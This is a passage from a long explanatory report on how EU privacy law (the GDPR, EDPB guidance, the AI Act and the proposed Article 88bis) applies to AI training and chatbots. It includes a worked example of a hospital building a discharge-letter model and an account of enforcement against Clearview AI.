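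When a person objects matters even more than her grounds for objecting. If the patient objects before training starts, the company can delete her posts from the dataset with almost no effort. If she objects a month later, the company can keep them out of the next model, but the current one has already been trained on them. Meta's users had about six weeks between the announcement and the start of training. A person whose posts are collected by a scraper may get no warning.

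To deal with this, the EDPB suggests an opt-out list where people enter the details that identify them on particular sites, if possible before anyone scrapes those sites. But the patient would have to give a company she has never dealt with the username she uses to discuss her illness. She would also have to find every developer that might scrape the forum. A forum setting that all developers respected would be far easier for her to use.

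### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

Suppose the company skipped the assessment and trained on the health forum. The opinion distinguishes three situations, which matter both to the developer and to anyone who buys or licenses the model.

| Situation | Consequence for whoever uses the model |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and its developer uses it | If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, it cannot go on using them. Even without an order, the unlawful training counts against it when it assesses its interest in running the model. |
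| The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not make its use unlawful. |

The second situation is the most common, since most organisations use models that somebody else trained. If a clinic licenses the chatbot, the EDPB expects the clinic to consider where the training data came from and whether an authority or a court has found that the developer broke the law. The riskier the clinic's use for the people in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. Filters that the clinic cannot switch off count in its favour, because they reduce the chance that it will disclose anyone's data.

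The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that those systems comply with EU data-protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account, but the declaration does not prove compliance. The clinic will find it hard to get much better evidence, because the developers of most leading models don't disclose the sources of their training data. It can realistically ask for the developer's written assessment, search for decisions against the developer, and insist on a contract that obliges the developer to report any problem.

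The third situation leaves a limited loophole. A developer could train a model unlawfully, make it anonymous and then sell it freely, but an authority can still punish the developer for the original training. The EDPB also does not accept a mere assertion that a model is anonymous, and even a model with a strong differential privacy guarantee may fail its test. The GDPR continues to apply to any personal data users later type into the model.

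National law can be stricter. The EDPB cites a provision of Italy's data-protection code that bans the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

### A proposal to name AI in the GDPR

The rules described so far come from general provisions that don't mention AI. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c, which would state that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest.

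The member states at first explicitly rejected the proposed clause on AI's use of personal data, Article 88c, in a draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Denmark complained that without the clause it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). Ireland, which chaired the talks from July, brought the clause back as Article 88bis. The governments adopted it in their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

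According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis of the text, the article would let companies rely on legitimate interest instead of consent to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model. They would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, because that test is part of the legal basis. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to AI processing whichever legal basis the company used.

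The position would also create a narrow exception for special category data. A company could hold such data in a training set only if it had collected them incidentally and they were residual. If it found any, it would have to delete them. If that was technically impossible, it would have to keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would put into law roughly what the EDPB now derives from *GC and Others*, a ruling about search engines, so developers would no longer have to rely on that ruling.

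Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany objected mainly that the text protected trade secrets too weakly, according to KIberblick, so not all three votes should be read as a defence of privacy. A few weeks earlier, Germany had held up a vote and proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). It also wanted to restrict people's rights to information and correction against AI companies (noyb, 2026, *KI*).

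Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia objected to the AI clause itself. They argued that the GDPR has never singled out one technology, because lawmakers would then have to amend it for every new one. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Spain were not among the countries that voted against the final text.

Supporters say the clause would give developers certainty. The Brussels think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), counts it among the proposal's gains because legal doubt has held back AI development in Europe. Aura Salla, a conservative and one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. White reports that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said the measures in the package would cut compliance costs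 and boost innovation.

The privacy group noyb calls the clause a "digital expropriation". In noyb's *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems argues that AI companies' profits would typically take precedence over people's right to privacy. The group says companies could use decades-old chats and social media posts, including those of people who have never been customers of an AI company. It also dismisses the new safeguards because the articles they cite would apply anyway.

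noyb is largely right about the safeguards. The right to object already covers everything companies do on the basis of legitimate interest, so the clause could add to it only where a company relied on another legal basis. But noyb goes too far when it says the processing would automatically be lawful. On KIberblick's reading, the patient's reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of her posts would still count in the balancing of interests. The more plausible worry is that authorities and courts would take the new article as a signal to favour the developer in close cases.

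The supporters' case has a similar weakness. Developers can already rely on legitimate interest, as the EDPB confirmed in 2024 and the Cologne court in 2025. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a conference presentation, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor said in February 2026 that the law did not need a new provision to say so. It remains unclear whether using a particular set of posts is necessary and whether people's interests and rights override the developer's interests. Article 88bis will remove little of this uncertainty if it leaves those two tests unchanged, and it will reduce existing protection if it loosens them.

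The clause could also encourage companies to label ordinary data analysis as "AI". A shop that predicts its customers' purchases with simple statistics would have to justify doing so under the general rules, while a competitor that used a neural network on the same records could rely on an article written for AI. The risk to customers' privacy would be the same in both shops, which is why the objection from Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia matters in practice.

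In a survey by Ireland's Compliance Institute, 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals in financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small, and the objection applies as much to the present law as to the proposal, since organisations can already use personal data without consent if they pass the three-step test.

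None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiations with the Council and the Commission only after that. Its two lead negotiators had more than 1,500 amendments to work through in October, and they disagree sharply. Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda", while her Social Democrat colleague Marina Kaljurand says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Until they and the governments agree, a developer that trains on public posts must still pass the three-step test under the existing GDPR.

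## Is consent enough, and what is owed to people who never agreed?

A developer with a legitimate interest can train on the patient's forum posts without asking her. Many critics think it should have to ask for her consent, but that would not protect her mother, whose illness she mentioned, and it may protect the patient herself less than it seems.

### The case for asking

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A dinner guest, for example, would be trespassing without an invitation. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this effect of consent "moral magic", and the law professor Daniel Solove applies the phrase to privacy law in *Murky Consent* (2023).

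The argument for consent rests on autonomy. The patient's worries about her pregnancy are hers to share, and a company that takes them for its product without asking treats her merely as a source of text. On this view, she has a complaint even if the model never reveals what she wrote. A hospital that took an extra vial of blood during a routine test and sold it would wrong its patients in the same way, even if they hardly missed the blood. Leaving out her message when she refuses would also barely affect the developer if, as it may argue, one message among billions makes no difference to the model.

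Asking for consent also respects people who would say yes. Some patients would gladly give their chats to researchers who study antidepressants in pregnancy, and a law that forbade this would overrule them. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) accepts that consent to data use is often not meaningful, but points out that paternalistic rules deny people's freedom to choose even more directly.

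### Where individual choice breaks down

Few people read privacy policies, and reading them all would take hundreds of hours, according to research cited in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Shorter notices solve only part of the problem, because a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter. Nissenbaum calls this the "transparency paradox". *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox*, a summary of another of Solove's articles, adds that people who manage their privacy badly may be acting rationally, because the work never ends.

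Even someone who reads a consent form carefully can't foresee later uses. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers, believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins, which affected every Havasupai, including those who had never given blood. The university settled with the tribe in 2010 and returned the remaining samples.

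Information about one person is often also information about others, and genetic data is an extreme case. In 2018 Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that a DNA database covering 2 per cent of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of almost everyone in that population. Similarly, a patient who allows an AI system to be trained on her chats also allows it to be trained on information about everyone she mentions in them.

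People who share no relatives or friends with her can expose her too. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who agree to disclose their data let a company draw conclusions about everyone else. Suppose 10 million people have asked a chatbot about nausea and vitamins, and its operator wants to know how many of them are pregnant. It studies only the later chats of those who agree. If n people agree and they are typical of the rest, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is at most about

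1 / √n

| Share who agree | People studied | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 |

So if 99 per cent refuse, the operator still learns the pattern almost perfectly and can apply it to the patient, who also refused. Real predictions use many more clues and need more data, and people who agree may differ from those who don't. But one more refusal makes almost no difference. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this kind of inference either.

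Writers on group privacy conclude that individual rights protect the wrong thing. The philosopher Luciano Floridi compares most people to sardines. Fishermen use the net to catch the shoal, so the shoal needs protection. Finding someone to speak for a group is difficult. The Havasupai have a tribal government that can refuse a study, but people who ask chatbots about nausea don't know that they form a group, and they may disagree about what they want.

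### What chatbot companies do by default

King and colleagues examined 28 policies and help documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The table shows what the documents state, which may differ from what the companies do.

| Company (chatbot) | Trains on chats by default | Offers a clear opt-out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
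|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers inferred Amazon's practice from a notice in its chatbot. Only Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Microsoft also said it didn't train on data from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on theirs only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably treated them like adults.

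Anthropic had been the exception, since it used to train on chats only if users opted in. In August 2025, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) presented a change to this policy as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate. Existing users had to answer a pop-up by 8 October to keep using Claude, but the switch allowing training was already on. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they refuse.

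By September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all used chats for training by default, and Meta's rules differed by country, according to Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026). Opting out did not erase what users had already shared. Gemini users who turn off the setting that allows training also lose their lasting chat history, because Google then keeps new chats for only 72 hours. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) reports that Google may keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer has already read it.

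Business customers' data is usually exempt from training by default. Individuals can't get the same protection simply by paying for a plan, because Anthropic's change covered its paid Pro and Max plans, and Google's help pages don't distinguish between free and paid users. Companies can evidently run a chatbot without training on customers' data when those customers have enough bargaining power to insist.

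Defaults matter because most people leave them alone. In an experiment published in 2001, Steven Bellman, Eric Johnson and Gerald Lohse asked people online whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. Only 48 per cent agreed when they had to tick a box to be contacted, but 96 per cent left the box blank when ticking it meant refusing contact. The chatbot companies don't appear to publish how many users turn training off, but a low figure would be poor evidence that the rest approve.

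Third parties may also receive what users tell a chatbot. KREMER LEGAL's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026) summarises a study of nine chatbots by the IMDEA Networks Institute in Spain. Three of the web versions passed automatically written summaries of chats to third parties. Five let third parties open whole conversations through publicly accessible links. Opting out of having chats used for training does not stop these transfers. Wannenmacher's *KI-Chatbots* (2026) singles out Grok as especially risky.

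### Adverts in the conversation

An advertiser can learn far more from a chat than from a search. King and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they have HIV and that they caught it by injecting drugs. An advert can also reach people at a vulnerable moment, such as when a patient is deciding whether to replace her antidepressant with a herbal supplement. LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data-protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, warned on 1 October about the data-protection risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots.

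Two weeks earlier, the Regional Court of Cologne had ruled on such a case. Snapchat, a messaging app open to anyone aged 13 or over, includes a chatbot called My AI. Before first using it, people had to tap "Okay" on a notice which mentioned that My AI could personalise adverts using what they told it (Pfitzer, *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, 2026). Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued, arguing that the bot encourages people to share personal details (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen*, 2026).

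The court held that Snap Group Limited, the London company that German users contract with, needs explicit consent to process sensitive data from the chats, even when users volunteer it. Föhlisch reports in *LG Köln* that the court also confirmed that pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. This first-instance ruling is stricter than the Higher Regional Court of Cologne's decision on Meta, which concerned training on public posts. But Snap could presumably comply by showing a clearer notice, and a 15-year-old who wants to talk to the bot may tap "I agree" as quickly as "Okay".

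### What asking everyone would cost

In 2020 British researchers used a system called OpenSAFELY to analyse the health records of 17 million adults in England and find out who was most likely to die of Covid-19. They didn't seek each patient's consent, which would have taken months they didn't have. Their software ran where the records were already stored, so the researchers received results but no copy of the records. Requiring consent can also distort medical findings. In 2009 Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed studies of this and found that people who allowed researchers to use their records often differed from those who refused in age, income or health, but not in a consistent direction that researchers could correct for.

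Companies make a similar argument about languages. King and colleagues quote Microsoft's claim that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. That is plausible for languages with little text on the web, but it doesn't show that companies must take the data by default. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked its community to record sentences in Māori. In ten days it collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people, enough to build a speech recognition system. People agreed because they trusted the broadcaster, which has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies.

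Strict rules may also favour large firms. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside services, such as advertising and analytics tools, just after the GDPR took effect, and that a standard measure of market concentration among those services rose by 17 per cent. If only 2 per cent of users allow training, a chatbot with 700 million users still gets data from 14 million people, whereas a start-up with 50,000 gets data from 1,000. But loose rules favour large firms too, because Meta and Microsoft can add data from their other products, and a start-up has no other products to draw on.

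The medical argument is the much stronger of the two. It supports tightly controlled research in the public interest, but does little to justify a company using a patient's chats for a general chatbot.

### Alternatives to individual consent

The smallest change would be to keep consent but make opt-in the default. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require this for training. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes the weaker demand that people always be able to opt out. Opt-in would stop companies from treating silence as agreement, but the patient would still have to judge risks she can't foresee, and the people in her messages would have no say.

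Payment would give her, but not her mother, something in return. But if a company with 700 million users shared out $1 billion a year, each would receive about $1.40. Larger payments would mainly tempt people who need the money, so better-off people would be the ones who kept their privacy.

A data trust would bargain on behalf of its members, with trustees who have a legal duty to them. It could afford lawyers and read the contracts, which solves the problem of unread notices. But if 1 per cent of users are enough to learn a pattern, as in the pregnancy example, a trust that represents half of all users can't stop a company from learning it from the other half. Trusts have better prospects where data are scarce, as with Māori speech.

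Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to use people's data against their interests. Solove would combine such duties with consent that grants only a weak, restricted licence. Under a duty of loyalty, a chatbot company could not sell information about the patient's fears to a supplement maker, even if she had agreed to it. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 to a closely related proposal, arguing that a company that depends on targeted adverts can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Courts might therefore interpret the duty so weakly that little changes. A duty owed only to customers would also fail to protect people like the mother.

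Bans on particular uses protect people whether or not they are customers. The EU's Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms to target adverts using profiles built from special category data, though some chatbots may not count as online platforms. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions, demands that nobody collect educational data as raw material for AI training. Pupils can hardly refuse the software their school uses, so their consent means little. The strongest objection to bans is that they stop helpful uses along with harmful ones. A complete ban on training with educational data might block a reading tool for dyslexic children whose parents would gladly have agreed.

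A ban can be narrow, however. Forbidding companies to use health information from chats to choose adverts would take very little away from patients and would not affect medical research. It would also protect the patient's mother, who doesn't know that anyone has written about her and so could never opt out, claim a payment or join a trust.

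## How does a project team turn legal duties into a design?

Even a narrow AI project, such as software that drafts a hospital's discharge letters, is subject to the GDPR from the moment someone copies the first patient record. The team has to settle its legal questions early because the answers determine which records it may use, where the model runs and what the doctors see.

### Design, security and impact assessments

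Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design. A controller must build in measures that put principles such as data minimisation into practice, both when it decides how to process personal data and while it processes them. It may weigh the cost, the available technology and the risk to people, so a hospital has to do more than a bakery with a mailing list. The article also requires data protection by default. Unless someone decides otherwise, a system may use only the data each purpose needs, and the same limit applies to how long the controller keeps the data and how many people can open them. A drafting tool that loaded a patient's whole medical history to write a letter about one week on a ward would be hard to defend.

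Article 32 covers security and binds processors as well as controllers. It names encryption and pseudonymisation as possible measures and requires organisations to test their safeguards regularly. For a language model, it makes sense for those tests to include attempts to extract training data.

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. It names large-scale use of health data as one such case. The controller describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures to address them. If the risk would still be high with those measures in place, the controller must consult the data-protection authority under Article 36 before processing starts. The authority then has eight weeks to reply, or 14 if the case is complex.

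The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a template for data protection impact assessments in April. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* notes that the EDPB still has to adopt a final version and that controllers may use another format. Developers of general models may also need an assessment. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google should have done one for its language model PaLM 2.

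### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision about them that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that need such a decision, and decisions that a law authorises. When the exception is consent or a contract, the person can still demand that a human review the decision.

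The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a loan applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

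Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the reasoning behind the ruling. A low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If the score counted only as preparation, the agency that calculated it would have made no decision, and the bank could say that its own decision was not automated. The applicant would then lose the protection of Article 22.

A bank presumably draws strongly on a score that it overrules in 2 per cent of cases, and not on one that it overrules in 40 per cent, but the test leaves a wide grey area in between. A team that builds a scoring tool therefore can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee sign the final letter, and has to find out how often that employee overrules the score.

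### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies alongside the GDPR and defines its own roles for organisations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act as amended in July 2026. Under that text, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system. These roles don't match the GDPR's exactly. FPF's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* explains that a provider is likely to be a controller while it builds a system from personal data, but more likely a processor when it later supports a customer's use of that system.

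The EU AI Act bans some practices that invade privacy, such as scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, or using people's biometric data to infer their race, politics or sexual orientation. It generally doesn't cover development work before a system enters service, so the GDPR is the main law that applies during training.

Most of the Act's other duties concern high-risk systems, and many of these duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Public bodies that use certain high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on all fundamental rights, including equal treatment. According to the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, this assessment may refer to the GDPR assessment. EDRi worries that organisations will use this as a shortcut and look only at data protection.

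The July amendment also widened a rule on bias. Testing whether a model treats an ethnic group worse usually takes special category data. The Act used to allow this only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reasons that harmful bias can also come from the way a deployer uses a system, or from systems outside the high-risk class. The new Article 4a therefore extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models, where the use is strictly necessary to find and correct bias that could endanger people's health, harm their rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Six conditions apply:

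- no other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would do the job;
- the organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date measures, including pseudonymisation;
- it controls and documents who has access;
- no other party receives the data or can open them;
- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends;
- its records explain why it needed them.

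Because of the deletion rule, an organisation may have to collect the same sensitive data a second time if its model becomes biased again after an update.

### A hospital builds a letter-writing model

Suppose a public hospital in the EU discharges 50,000 patients a year. For each patient, a hospital doctor writes a letter telling the family doctor what was wrong and which drugs the patient should take. The hospital wants to fine-tune an open-weight language model on old letters so that the model can draft new ones from a patient's notes. The hospital and all its figures are invented.

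The hospital is the controller. It hires a software firm as its processor to run the training on the hospital's servers. The contract forbids the firm from copying records or using them for its own products. Under the AI Act, the hospital is both provider and deployer because it has the system developed and uses it under its own name. If it had bought a finished product, the vendor would be the provider.

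The team writes down one purpose, drafting discharge letters for a doctor to check. Software that only turns notes into a letter is probably not high-risk. If it also recommended doses, it could count as a medical device and would probably become high-risk, so the team leaves that feature out. The team also rejects a proposal to end each letter with a score for how much home nursing the patient needs. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the hospital itself would probably be making automated decisions if the town's care office nearly always followed the score.

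The hospital's legal basis is its public task under national law, because public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks. It also needs an exception to the ban on processing health data. The exception for medical care fits a letter about a patient now on the ward. It less clearly covers training on letters about patients who went home two years ago. That depends on national law, so the team gets a written legal opinion before it copies any data. Consent would be a poor substitute, because sick people may not feel free to refuse the hospital that treats them.

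Patients can still object, and the hospital has to tell them about the new purpose before training. The exception for disproportionate effort covers only data that a controller got from someone else, and much of the information in the letters came from the patients themselves. The team therefore uses only the letters of patients it can reach through the hospital's online portal, and gives them eight weeks to object before it assembles the training set.

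The team then has to decide how many letters it needs. It trains the model on 5,000, then 10,000, then 20,000, and each time asks doctors what share of the drafts they could send with light editing. The share rises from 70 to 78 to 79 per cent. Because the last 10,000 letters add only one percentage point, the team deletes them and keeps the model trained on 10,000. It also leaves out psychiatric letters and the family history field, which describes relatives who may never have been patients there.

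A filter replaces names and numbers with invented ones but misses about 4,000, so the hospital treats the model's weights as patient data.

The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) starts with a systematic description of the processing, which the team can now write. The risk assessment borrows from a European Commission method for EU-funded AI research. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that this method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averages across rights, so several minor risks can't hide a serious danger to patients' health. The hospital calls its levels low, medium, high and very high.

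| What could go wrong | Likelihood and severity before | Measures | Likelihood and severity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter gives the wrong dose | High, very high | The prescribing system fills in the drug list instead of the model; a doctor approves each letter | Low, very high |
| A draft contains another patient's details | Medium, high | Filter; extraction tests; a warning for any name that isn't in the patient's own notes | Low, high |
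| An employee uses the tool to read a neighbour's notes | Medium, high | Access only for staff treating the patient; a log of every draft | Low, high |
| The software firm keeps records | Medium, high | Training on hospital servers; no export; contract and audit | Low, high |
| Drafts are worse for some groups of patients | Medium, high | Tests for each group before launch and after updates | Low, high |

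Taking doses from the prescribing system is the simplest and most useful measure in the table. The doses are already recorded there, so there is no reason to let a language model write them.

The team also tries differential privacy, with an epsilon of 8 per patient, but the share of drafts with a factual error rises from 4 to 9 per cent. Such errors could affect any future patient, whereas only the hospital's clinicians can query the model, so the team decides against differential privacy and records why. As a result, the hospital can't call the model anonymous or give it to the hospital in the next town, and it must guard the weights as carefully as the letters. If it later wants to share a model, it will have to train another version and assess the risks again.

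Doctors suspect that drafts leave out more when a patient spoke through an interpreter. Needing an interpreter isn't special category data in itself, so the team first compares letters for patients who used an interpreter with letters for those who didn't. It may use records of ethnicity only if that comparison can't answer the question. Hospital staff would then have to run the test without the software firm, because those records may be used only on the condition that no other party has access to them.

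The remaining risk is factual errors, which the model will put into 4 per cent of drafts, or about 2,000 a year. Doctors in a pilot caught 90 per cent of them, and at that rate about 200 faulty letters a year would go out. In a sample of letters that doctors had written unaided, the hospital found errors in 1 per cent, or about 500 a year. The tool therefore reduces the number of faulty letters as long as doctors catch more than 75 per cent of its mistakes. Doctors may read less carefully once they are used to good drafts, so the team inserts known errors into test drafts every month and will suspend the tool if the catch rate falls below 80 per cent.

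The assessment lists these 200 letters, the identifiers that the filter missed and the chance that an insider could extract one. The data protection officer gives an opinion, and the hospital's director accepts the remaining risk in writing. The hospital concludes that this risk isn't high, so it doesn't have to consult the authority. It will review the assessment after three months and whenever the model or its purpose changes.

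### Which measure serves which duty

The hospital needed only some of the available safeguards. Each helps with certain duties but not others, and none provides a legal basis.

| Measure | Duties it helps to meet | Duties it does not touch |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and deleting data | Minimisation, storage limitation, design (Article 25) | Informing people; correcting false answers |
| Pseudonymisation | Design and security (Articles 25 and 32) | Rights of access and erasure, which still apply |
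| Differential privacy | Confidentiality; evidence that a model is anonymous | Accuracy, which it can reduce; protection of prompts and logs |
| Federated learning | Minimisation of what sites exchange | Legal basis; informing people; memorisation in the finished model |
| Private inference | Security of prompts; storage limitation | Lawfulness of the training; accuracy |
| Limits on an agent's access | Protection by default; purpose limitation | Lawfulness of data already in the model |
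| Retraining without a person's data | Erasure; the right to object | The original breach, if the training was unlawful |
| Output filter | Confidentiality; sometimes erasure | Removal of data from the weights |
| Review by a person who can overrule the system | Accuracy; Article 22 | Minimisation; security of the training data |

A team that reads only the middle column can spend its whole budget on encryption and still break the law by failing to tell people what it is doing.

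### What the Irish regulator kept finding

That mistake is common, judging by the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The report, published in September, reviews the Irish regulator's supervision of about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The regulator studies a company's plans and risk assessments, ideally before launch, and recommends changes.

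The work has grown quickly. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for 25 per cent of the regulator's dealings with controllers by May 2026. Generative AI made up 79 per cent of that share, or about a fifth of all dealings.

The two issues that stood out were whether companies could rely on legitimate interest to train AI systems and whether they gave people enough information. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72 per cent of the supervisors' "decisions" involved transparency. Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations.

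Some companies told people how their data would be used only after they had started using it, and the regulator says a later notice can't fix that. Others published notices that were hard to find, weren't written for users, or belonged to features that people didn't use. Companies sometimes had a reason to say little, because fraudsters may evade a detection system if they learn how it works. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* cites a chatbot on the shopping site Etsy as an example of weak information, including on how long the company keeps data.

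The 72 per cent measures how often the issue came up and is only weak evidence of how much harm it did. A missing notice is also easier to spot in a company's paperwork than a model that leaks phone numbers. The companies were mostly large multinationals that took part voluntarily, so hospitals and small firms may make different mistakes.

Early supervision by a regulator can still change a product. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the regulator's work that year led to new safeguards in Meta's and LinkedIn's AI training, and the regulator also reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment for ChatGPT Agent. But its recommendations are not binding, and a company that rejects one may face no further consequences until the regulator uses its formal powers.

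## How are privacy rules for AI enforced, in Europe and elsewhere?

An EU data-protection authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order the company to stop using people's data or to delete it. Authorities have used these powers against several well-known AI companies, but have often struggled to collect the fines or defend them in court.

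### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of people from websites and social media and sells searches of its collection, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to their sources. Clearview says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

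In a May 2024 decision, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million. According to the EDPB's summary, Clearview had no legal basis for using the photographs and no right to process biometric data. It also did not properly tell people that it had their pictures, left two requests for access unanswered and had no representative in the EU. France, Greece and Italy had each fined it €20 million in 2022. The IAPP reports that the Greek fine was more than double that authority's previous record and followed a complaint on behalf of one person who had asked to see her data.

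The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but Clearview's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had no customers or premises in France and was not subject to EU privacy law, according to Fortune (2024). Clearview has mostly ignored the authorities instead of arguing the point in court. It did not object to the Dutch decision, so it lost its chance to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. American courts traditionally refuse to collect other countries' fines. Biometric Update reports that Italy's fine was still unpaid three years later and that Clearview still held Italians' data despite an order to delete it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges, which could send Clearview's managers to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

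Clearview has fought only the British case. The UK's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026.

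Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the court has been asked to decide whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK and, if not, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers. If it does, the court must also decide whether Clearview still escapes UK law because those customers are foreign governments. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Even if the Commissioner wins, the case returns to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law.

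Clearview has argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This suggests the company fears deletion more than the fine, presumably because it would have to work out which of its billions of images show people in the UK.

Lawsuits against Clearview in the US, its home country, have had more effect. Illinois lets people sue companies that take their face or fingerprint data without consent. To settle one such case, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the US. A separate settlement would have given the people in the database a stake in the company. A federal appeals court has since rejected that settlement, partly because its benefits were "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class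 Rift*.

### Italy against OpenAI and Replika

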